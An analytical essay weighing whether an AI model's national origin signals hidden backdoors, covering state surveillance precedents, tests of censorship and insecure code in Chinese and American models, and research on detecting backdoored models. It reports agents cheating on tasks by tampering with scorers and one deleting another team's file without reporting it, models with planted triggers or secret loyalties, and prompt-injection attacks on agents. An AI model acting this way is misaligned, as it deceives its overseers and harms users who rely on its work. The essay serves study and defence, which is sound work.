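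Section 702 and national security letters help agencies collect information that a provider handles, so they are much less suited to ordering a backdoor in published weights. The developer of a self-hosted model handles none of its users' prompts. The British and Australian powers are better suited to ordering a backdoor because they can require a company to change its product, but it is uncertain whether either law covers a developer that only publishes weights. The Australian Act also forbids systemic weaknesses, and a backdoor in every copy of a popular model would seem to be one. China's intelligence law has no comparable exclusion.

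Companies have contested such demands, with mixed results. Yahoo fought an order under section 702's predecessor and lost in secret in 2008, after the government had asked for fines of $250,000 a day. The public learned the details in 2014. In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple publicly refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock it.

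In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. The law prevented Apple from confirming this. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers and brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which in April rejected the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. In August the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported a new demand covering only British users.

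As far as the public knows, Apple avoided building a worldwide backdoor, but its British customers still lost protection. The order became public only because it was leaked.

### Hidden instructions and secret loyalties

The known undisclosed changes to American AI were made to hosted services, not weights. Like most chatbots, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, receives a system prompt, text that the operator adds before the user's words. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval.

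On 14 May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and tighten its reviews. Users noticed quickly because the behaviour was crude. Neither incident involved a government, but if xAI's explanations are true, individual employees twice altered a chatbot with millions of users without their managers' consent.

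An insider's change to a model's training could be much harder to notice than a change to its prompt. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that company leaders, heads of state or other insiders could make a model secretly loyal to themselves. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The paper's argument is mainly about future models.

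The risk from insiders depends more on how a developer controls access than on its nationality. If *n* people can alter training unsupervised and each has an independent chance *q* of being willing to misuse that access, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 200 people and a *q* of one in a thousand, that is about 18 percent. Requiring two people to approve every change would greatly lower the risk in either San Francisco or Hangzhou. It would protect less against a founder or government that can instruct both people.

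Park and Shih suggest that a foreign state could also influence Western models through the crowdsourcing platforms where developers buy much of their training data. According to press reports, these platforms vet workers lightly, so a state could get paid to submit slanted examples. Park and Shih stress that nobody has proved this has happened.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government openly pressured the AI developer Anthropic. The company's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private production.

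Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon went ahead with the supply-chain label, which the government had previously reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a separate law.

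The dispute with the Pentagon was about terms of use, and both sides conducted it largely in public. Nobody has alleged that the Pentagon asked for a backdoor. Even so, the dispute weakens any claim that American developers are free from state pressure. A government that is a major customer can punish refusal without passing a new law, and the threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that officials were prepared to argue they could compel a developer to supply a model on their terms.

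The dispute also shows how a company can refuse the government in the United States. Anthropic's executives criticised the government by name, stayed free and won at least a temporary ruling. It is hard to imagine Moonshot's founders doing the same to China's defence ministry. But a public dispute over contract terms is weak evidence of how any company would respond to a classified request it could not discuss.

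### China's suspicion of Nvidia

Chinese officials have made the same argument about American hardware. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. The agency cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and said American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

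The Chinese agency's case against Nvidia's H20 chip rests on almost the same premises as the American case against Qwen. Nvidia is subject to American law, some American politicians openly wanted control over exported chips, and Chinese buyers could not fully inspect the hardware. The agency published no evidence of a backdoor, so its argument justified questions and testing but did not show that the H20 was compromised. People who think that conclusion is fair to Nvidia should accept the equivalent one for Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

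### The elliptic-curve seeds

Suspicion of an American source turned out to be wrong in another case involving the NSA. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that became some of the most widely used in cryptography. A standard procedure had generated part of each curve's definition from a starting number called a seed. The NSA had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification" (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Some cryptographers worried that the agency had tried enormous numbers of seeds until it found curves with a weakness that only it knew about. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke about a pay rise.

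In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using its Claude model, found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda wrote his own program to check this and got the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The seed for P-256, perhaps the best-known curve, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 universal time.

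This leaves very little room for a deliberate choice. Valsorda generously supposes that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. That gives about a billion options (63 million × 16), which cryptographers call 30 bits of freedom. The attack that two critics had described used 70 bits, or about 10²¹ options. About half of the seeds that passed the known criteria were never published, and the reason is still unexplained.

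Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that suspicion of the curves had been reasonable, since the NSA did put a backdoor in Dual EC. Juniper's version of Dual EC runs on P-256, one of those curves, but the curve was sound and the weakness came from the relation between Dual EC's two points. The NSA had supplied unexplained numbers for both standards, so a rule of distrusting whatever it supplied would have been right about Dual EC and wrong about the curves. Mathematical analysis exposed the possible trap in Dual EC, and reconstruction cleared the curves.

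It took 26 years to clear the curves of suspicion, though, and the method worked because anyone can now rerun the calculation in minutes. The same method wouldn't work for Qwen, because nobody outside Alibaba can rerun its training to see whether the same weights come out.

### How much the symmetry reply proves

The cases show that the United States and its allies have been able and willing to plant hidden weaknesses in products that foreigners trusted, so the argument for distrust cannot treat that ability or willingness as unique to China. The argument also cannot rest mainly on the wording of Chinese law, because the American operations relied on ownership, payment, an informant and intercepted parcels rather than a statute that forced a manufacturer to help. Chinese agencies could use similar methods, and so could American agencies, even if an AI developer had the legal right to refuse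 to help them.

Counting known cases would be a poor way to compare the United States and China. The American record is longer partly because the American press is freer. Leakers and reporters have exposed several American operations, while comparable Chinese ones would be much harder to report.

Defenders of American suppliers reply that courts, journalists and the right to refuse make abuse less likely and easier to correct. This argument has some merit, since Yahoo and Apple could at least argue before judges, and NIST abandoned Dual EC after the press reports. No Chinese developer is known to have won a comparable dispute with a security agency. These protections should lower a buyer's estimate of the chance that an American developer has secretly complied with an order.

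They should not lower it to zero. No court exposed or stopped any of the operations in the table, and the free press did not report the full story of Crypto AG until the CIA had owned the company for almost half a century. RSA kept Dual EC as its default for six years after researchers explained the danger.

American law also protects Americans much better than it protects foreigners. Section 702 bars the government from targeting Americans, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court examines how agencies handle information about them, but a user in Jakarta or Berlin gets little of that protection. Likewise, the FBI did not itself review messages from ANOM phones in the United States, where the law on interception is stricter.

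So the symmetry reply is strongest for users outside the United States and its closest allies. An Indian ministry has good reason to apply similar scrutiny to Llama and Qwen, because India bought Crypto's machines and has a disputed border with China. A NATO government can reasonably fear China more, though Spain and Italy were allies when the CIA read their messages. The Pentagon has no such reason to fear its own government, but preferring American suppliers did not protect federal users of Juniper's devices from a weakness that the NSA had designed and someone else took over.

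## What tests of Chinese and American models have found

If a model's origin is a useful warning sign, the differences between Chinese and American models should be large compared with the differences among models from developers in the same country. Testers have measured models' political answers, the security of the code they write, their resistance to attack and their cheating on tasks. Origin predicts political answers well but barely predicts cheating. Some Chinese models write less secure code for certain customers, but nobody has established why.

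### Political answers

Hirundo, the company behind the Qwen3-Coder experiment, wrote 500 questions to measure how closely a model follows the Chinese Communist Party's line. Luria reports that 89.8 percent of answers from the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were censored or party-aligned. Another company, Interpretic AI, put 145 political questions in Chinese to Qwen3.8-27B. A second language model judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (86.7 percent) to be censored, according to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

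Both companies publish altered versions of Qwen, so a high starting figure suits them. Interpretic also does not identify the judge. But researchers with no such product found the same pattern. A February 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, from which Interpretic took its questions, compared models from China with models from elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The US agency NIST says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did, so the American models evidently repeated a few too.

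A model's answers can depend heavily on the language of the question. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic (NIST published both evaluations). A company that tested Kimi only in English could miss most of the censorship its Chinese-speaking customers would encounter. In the *PNAS Nexus* comparison, every model, Chinese or not, refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

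Refusals are only the most visible part of the slant. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) argues that Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models both to decline sensitive questions and to speak positively about anything related to China. The slant also affects answers about other countries. For CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, researchers asked models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities outside China. Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers dropped the country in question and recited Beijing's positions.

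The original developer's country is a weaker guide to how a derivative model behaves. Interpretic's altered Qwen censored 4 of the 113 sensitive answers, and Hirundo's altered Qwen3.6 scored 2.8 percent on Hirundo's own questions. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that produced the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a second model, distilled from it, that produced an answer stating that the evidence showed there had been "internment-type facilities." Interpretic cautions that a full answer can still be wrong.

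American models have slants too. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Elon Musk's Grok has also shown a bias toward Musk himself. Uren (2025) wrote that DeepSeek and Grok both "toe the party line". That same month, users found Grok ranking Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on manipulative prompts.

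A developer's nationality is a poor guide to slants like Grok's, which depend on one company's training choices or one owner's wishes. It does help predict the slants of Chinese models, because they share a cause in the state's content rules. Those rules are no reason to expect nationality to predict other kinds of behaviour equally well.

### Three studies of insecure code

Three companies have tested whether Chinese models write weaker code for customers Beijing dislikes. All three kept the programming task the same and changed the description of the customer.

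| Study | Models | How the testers graded the code | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, November 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with Western models for comparison | A language model scored it | No customer named, against an industrial control system in Tibet | 19% vulnerable, against 27.2% |
| Booz Allen, May 2026 | Four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 | Several scoring methods | No customer named, against a US government agency | Score up 130% for Qwen3-Coder, up 20% and 5% for two others, flat for Kimi, down 18% for Claude |
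| Hirundo (Luria), October 2026 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Ready-made attacks on the running app | A Chinese defence contractor, against a US one | 59% hackable, against 70% |

CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's full weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 descriptions of the customer, including a blank one, and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person separately scored 85 of the answers, and the judging model identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 percent of them.

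Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, often after writing a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning. The refusal itself was then a single line. Many of these biases were even stronger in the smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so using Llama as the base did not prevent them.

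The headline figure is weaker evidence than the general pattern. Each description produced at most 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). If both percentages rest on 250 answers, the 8.2-point gap has a standard error of about 3.8 points, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about 3 percent of comparisons. CrowdStrike had 120 descriptions to compare with the blank one, so three or four should differ by that much in one direction or the other even if none had any effect. The descriptions that stood out share a theme, which is better evidence because chance differences would be just as likely to appear for the retailers and car makers on the list.

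The language model that judged the code could also be a source of error. It might mark code more harshly when the code mentions Tibet, and a check of 85 randomly chosen answers would include very few that mention it.

### Booz Allen's five models

Booz Allen tested the widest range of models, but its results are the least clear. Its technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, of which the testers could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. If these were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, each combination would have seven or eight scored programs. The actual numbers vary because Booz Allen repeated some key tests up to 15 times, and its charts give no margins of error.

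The finding that "three of four" Chinese models wrote weaker code for the US government includes a 5 percent rise that could easily be noise. Qwen's 130 percent rise is much harder to dismiss, but it is a rise in a vulnerability score and does not mean that 130 percent more programs could be hacked.

The comparison also changes more than the customer's nationality. For some experiments, Booz Allen replaced the one-line description with a paragraph. The neutral version described the model only as a senior software engineer, while the American version added a major defence contractor, classified systems, rigorous security review and two named federal standards. Those additions may lead a model to attempt a longer, more elaborate program, with more places for mistakes. Booz Allen labels the 130 percent result both a "trigger" and a "persona" comparison, so it is unclear which wording produced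 the figure. The testers also wrote a better-matched pair, an American and a Chinese telecoms engineer with similar instructions, but the 130 percent figure does not come from that pair.

Booz Allen's refusal results contradict each other. Its test used 20 prompts about work for American agencies, some directed against China and others against Russia. The comparison is useful because a model that refuses only the Chinese version cannot simply be avoiding military work. According to the appendix, every Chinese vendor's model accepted the Russian versions and refused the Chinese ones "in all cases". But the chart shows average refusal rates on China-related tasks ranging from 8 percent for one Chinese model to 80 percent for another. If the chart is right, a buyer would learn more from knowing the specific model than from knowing its country of origin.

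Booz Allen recommends that the government and critical infrastructure operators block Chinese models by default. The block would include Kimi K2.5, which showed no change in its code and, in Booz Allen's words, "performed best overall".

### Hirundo's running apps

Hirundo's test measures security most directly. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service, with registration, login and storage for each user's secrets, hundreds of times. It then attacked every working app with exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack succeeded, so nobody had to judge whether its code looked dangerous.

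The model built 190 apps for each customer, so the gap of 11 percentage points between the American and Chinese contractors has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The true gap could be as small as 1 point or as large as 21. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third for neutral customers. Even when the model was asked for secure code, 74 percent of the American contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59 percent for a neutral customer.

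According to anoni.net, Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11. A large new run would still test that task fairly, but the gap would probably be larger than on a typical task. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team.

Hirundo then trained the model further to remove its party alignment. The share of censored or slanted answers fell from 46.6 percent to 4.0 percent, and none of the three code gaps remained statistically significant. The censorship and the code gaps shrank together, which suggests that they have a common source. Luria presents the retraining result as the first proof that the weakness is in the weights, but Hirundo was already running the weights on its own machines, where nothing else belonging to Alibaba could have changed the answers, and CrowdStrike had done the same a year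 earlier.

### What a difference in averages can show

In Hirundo's figures, 70 of every 100 apps for the American contractor were hackable, but about 59 would have been hackable if the prompt had named the Chinese contractor instead. The customer's name therefore accounts for about 11 of the 70, or one in six, but inspecting an individual app would not reveal whether it was one of them.

This matters for buyers who test a model before adopting it. Booz Allen warns that many companies run each prompt only once, which gives them almost no information about a difference in rates. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like the one Hirundo found, a tester would need roughly 290 apps for each customer, about 100 more than Hirundo built.

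The overall failure rate may matter more than the gap. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that more than half of the apps failed even for the Chinese contractor, so anyone who uses Qwen's code needs other checks anyway. Checks that catch the usual flaws would also catch many of the extra ones, unless the extra ones are of an unusual kind, which none of the three companies has shown.

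An average also does not show whether a difference is deliberate. Someone could have planted it, but at least three other explanations fit, and testing each would take a different experiment.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted a trigger | One named target gets a particular flaw that similar targets do not | Compare the kinds of flaw across many named customers, and search the training data |
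| Side effect of censorship training | Weaker code for anyone the party condemns | Train two copies of one base model, only one of them on the censorship data, and compare their code |
| Chance, after many comparisons | The gap shrinks or disappears on repetition | Choose one comparison in advance and have another laboratory run it |
| Wording that changes more than nationality | Similar gaps for contractors from other countries, and in other countries' models | Change only the name of the country, and give American models the same prompts |

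Qwen's code got worse for American customers in both Booz Allen's and Hirundo's tests, even though the two companies used different tasks and grading methods, so chance is unlikely to explain everything.

Hirundo's alteration supports the explanation that CrowdStrike also favours for DeepSeek, that political training weakened the model's programming as a side effect. It isn't conclusive, because the extra training could also have damaged a planted trigger. Kimi's results are harder to explain as a side effect. CEIAS found party messaging in more of Kimi's answers than of DeepSeek's, yet Booz Allen found no change in Kimi's code. The two tests may have used different versions of Kimi, but political training evidently does not always weaken a model's programming.

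Wording probably explains part of the gap too. After Hirundo's alteration, the only comparison that was still significant showed worse apps for the American contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as the effect having moved from the country to the type of organisation. Booz Allen recorded something similar in MiniMax M2.5. When a prompt that named no country asked for air-defence software, the model's written reasoning cited a rule against helping any military, but the model still wrote the code, with more flaws than usual. Such a rule could weaken code for any country's military, including China's.

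American models can also react to irrelevant details about the user. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on programming puzzles, with and without a description of the developer they were helping. The 18 descriptions varied in nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, Gemini's solutions were correct slightly less often with a description than without one, by 1.54 percentage points on average. GPT-OSS did better with every description, by 3.4 to 5.7 percent.

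The GPT-OSS result suggests that comparisons with a neutral baseline can mislead. If any description at all changes a model's performance, comparing a prompt that names "a US government agency" with one that names nobody mixes the effect of naming that agency with the effect of adding a description. Booz Allen's headline comparison has this problem, which Hirundo avoids by comparing two defence contractors.

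Gupta and colleagues found no systematic pattern in security flaws, but this is weak evidence that American models lack the bias found in Qwen. Their descriptions were demographic ("an Indian woman", for example) and included no governments or armies, and their short algorithmic puzzles gave models few chances to mishandle passwords or leave out a login check. A much fairer comparison would give Hirundo's task to GPT-OSS, with Chinese, Iranian and American contractors as the customers. The nearest available result is Claude's 18 percent improvement for the US government, which comes from one model and an imperfect baseline.

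### No publicly demonstrated backdoor

Luria describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors". Neither company made that claim, and Booz Allen wrote in an appendix that the models "did not generate backdoors". This refers to the programs the models wrote, in which the testers found ordinary flaws but no secret entrances. A model could itself have a backdoor and still write only programs with ordinary flaws, if someone had trained it to make more mistakes for a certain customer.

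As of early December 2026, no one has publicly demonstrated a backdoor in a major model release from any country, apart from disclosed ones such as Gaperon's. The three code studies add only a little reassurance, because they covered only customers and topics that the testers could think of.

### Differences among developers in the same country

Early tests suggested that Chinese models had weaker safeguards than American ones. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, then DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

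Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that an agent had to read. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When the testers developed new attacks automatically, it withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Its safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but helped with all ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

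CAISI downloaded the Chinese weights and ran them without any outside filter. For the safeguard tests, it used the American models as their companies offer them to the public, including any additional filters the companies had set up. This comparison is realistic for someone choosing between self-hosting GLM and paying for Claude, but it is a poor test of whether nationality matters, because the American models were also closed and had extra protection.

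An American open-weight model can also do very badly against the same kind of attack. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from Gray Swan, an American AI security company, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Attackers who had 15 attempts to plant malicious instructions in what the model read succeeded 94.3 percent of the time.

Gray Swan's cheating test shows the widest differences within one country. The testers give agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and count how often an agent takes an illegitimate shortcut, such as tampering with the program that scores its work. In one case, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's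 Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal adds the following:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Several | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The open-weight models came from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The Chinese models fall between the best and worst American ones. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so even the developer's name is a weak guide without the model version.

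The seven lowest rates all belong to two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a buyer who chose a model only because it was American might do very well or very badly. The margins of error are wide enough (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5) that they could change the order in the middle of the ranking, but they are far too small to explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

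## Origin as a proxy for behaviour that cannot be checked

A buyer can test whether an agent cheats by giving it a set of tasks and counting the shortcuts it takes, but cannot test for a backdoor this way until somebody finds the trigger. The fourth premise of the argument for distrust is that users cannot check a model directly for hidden behaviour of this kind, and the conclusion is that they may therefore judge it by its country of origin.

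### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily test the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the bank could not tell this model from one without the backdoor.

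Call the honestly trained model *h* and the backdoored one *h′*. A detector *D* is a program that examines a model and either raises an alarm or stays silent. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient *D*, the difference

|Pr[*D* raises an alarm on *h′*] − Pr[*D* raises an alarm on *h*]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any similar fraction as the security setting *n* grows. A detector that caught 95 percent of the backdoored models would then also accuse about 95 percent of the honest ones.

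The proof covers only efficient detectors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but designers of encryption rely on similar assumptions. The models in the proof are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and do not write text.

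The theorem's scope depends on what the tester can see. It applies to any classifier if the tester can only send inputs and read the outputs. If the tester has the weights and the training data, the theorem applies only to two simple training methods, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. In those cases the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers.

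Someone who downloads Qwen has its weights, but Qwen is far more complicated than either of those networks. Nobody has proved whether a backdoor in weights like Qwen's can be hidden from every efficient test. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. Their argument does not depend on the trainer's nationality, and it applies equally to a company in the same city as the bank.

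A newer theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the concern. It applies to backdoors that a model learns only from the labels on its training examples. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from *m* examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, the model could not have learned it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

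The theorem helps against outsiders who slip poisoned documents into a developer's data. It helps much less against a developer acting on a state's orders, who could also control the randomness of training or write the weights directly, because it covers neither case. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which may not be available until after an attack.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some tasks, users can disarm a backdoor without finding it. They work out the answer to a question from the model's answers to several randomly altered versions of it, so the attacker's exact input never reaches the model. This requires a task whose correct answers follow a regular mathematical pattern, so it would not work for a task like writing a login page.

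### Sleeper Agents and the detectors that followed

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment of January 2024, adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour to correct it, failed to remove the backdoors planted in the models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so that they looked safe while the backdoor remained.

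In a more encouraging follow-up, Anthropic built probes, simple formulas that use a model's internal activity to predict whether the prompt it is processing will set off the backdoor. Given one prompt that would set it off and one that wouldn't, the best probes scored the first higher more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers could build a probe from just a pair of generic questions and answers, without knowing the trigger.

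But a probe of this kind examines prompts as they arrive, so it could stop an attack in progress but cannot tell a buyer beforehand whether a model has a backdoor. Anthropic also warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. One sign of this is that the best of 1,000 randomly chosen formulas scored 95.3 percent.

In February, Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner first gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then picks out recurring strings and checks whether adding one to ordinary prompts sharply changes the model's behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply, and five of six that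 made a model write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

Microsoft says that the scanner needs access to the weights, works best when a trigger always produces the same reply, and may miss some kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

Outside tests suggest that these limits are serious. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the scanner on 18 models trained to insert particular content whenever they performed a certain task, such as writing verse. The task triggered the behaviour, not a specific phrase, and the scanner flagged none of the models. It also missed two of four models that did have a trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's first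 step on a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor.

Other detectors have similar trouble. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*. The tester knew which behaviour to look for and had a list of about 24,000 candidate triggers that included the real one. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. Some models were so easy to jailbreak that random words worked nearly as well as the trigger, which hid the trigger but was also a warning sign. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of 16 models from an attacker who had adapted to the method.

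Auditors can also question a model at length. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have and conceal behaviours such as secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was correct in 35.5 percent of audits when the agent used ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent when it also had the best additional tool. Tools that read the models' internal activity did worse than the best tools that only prompted them, so having the weights helps less than one might expect.

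The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Users can now check a small model for an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger and reply, but they have no reliable way to check a very large model whose developer knows how the detectors work. A developer under orders from a security agency would presumably know this.

### When a proxy is rational

Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring, where an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) defines statistical discrimination as using people's observable characteristics as a proxy for hidden ones that affect the outcome. It can arise from imperfect information alone, without any dislike of the group.

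In the version that Edmund Phelps published in 1972, an applicant has a true skill *q*, and the employer sees only a test score *θ*, which is *q* plus random error. If the applicant's group has average skill *μ*, the employer's best estimate of *q* is

*wθ* + (1 − *w*)*μ*, where *w* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *σ*ₑ²).

Here *σ*² is the variance of skill within the group and *σ*ₑ² is the variance of the test's error. If the error variance is nine times the skill variance, *w* is 0.1, so the score counts for a tenth of the estimate and the group average for nine tenths. If the test is very accurate, the group average has little effect on the estimate.

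Kenneth Arrow's 1973 version begins with groups that do not differ. Employers believe that one group has fewer skilled workers, so they reward its members less for acquiring skills. Fewer members then acquire them, which makes the belief true.

For a buyer of AI models, the developer's country corresponds to the group and an audit to the test. Origin is a rational proxy for a given decision if it still predicts backdoors after the buyer has weighed all the other evidence worth collecting, and if knowing it changes which choice is best. As a simple example shows, origin can still predict backdoors without changing the best choice.

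### A worked example

Suppose a company is considering a Chinese model, C, and an American one, A. All figures are invented. The company estimates a 2 percent chance of a backdoor in C and a 0.2 percent chance in A. A backdoor would cause $10 million of harm, and either model would bring $100,000 of benefit. The company can pay for an audit that detects a backdoor with probability *d* and never flags a clean model.

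If *p* is the chance of a backdoor before the audit, the chance after a model passes is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

For C and an audit that catches 30 percent of backdoors, this is 0.014 ÷ 0.994, or about 1.41 percent. Multiplying by $10 million gives an expected loss of about $141,000.

| Expected loss | Model C | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| After passing an audit that catches 30% | $141,000 | $14,000 |
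| After passing an audit that catches 95% | $10,200 | $1,000 |

With the weaker audit, C's expected loss exceeds its benefit and A's does not, so the company should use A and reject C, even though both models passed the same audit and differ only in origin. With the stronger audit, C is still about ten times as risky as A, but both are worth using because each model's expected loss is now below its benefit.

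Origin could still decide the choice if the company needs only one model and the two are otherwise equal. A would then be better by about $9,200, even after the stronger audit. But C would be the better choice if it cost $10,000 less or were worth $10,000 more to the company. After the weaker audit, C would need an advantage of about $127,000.

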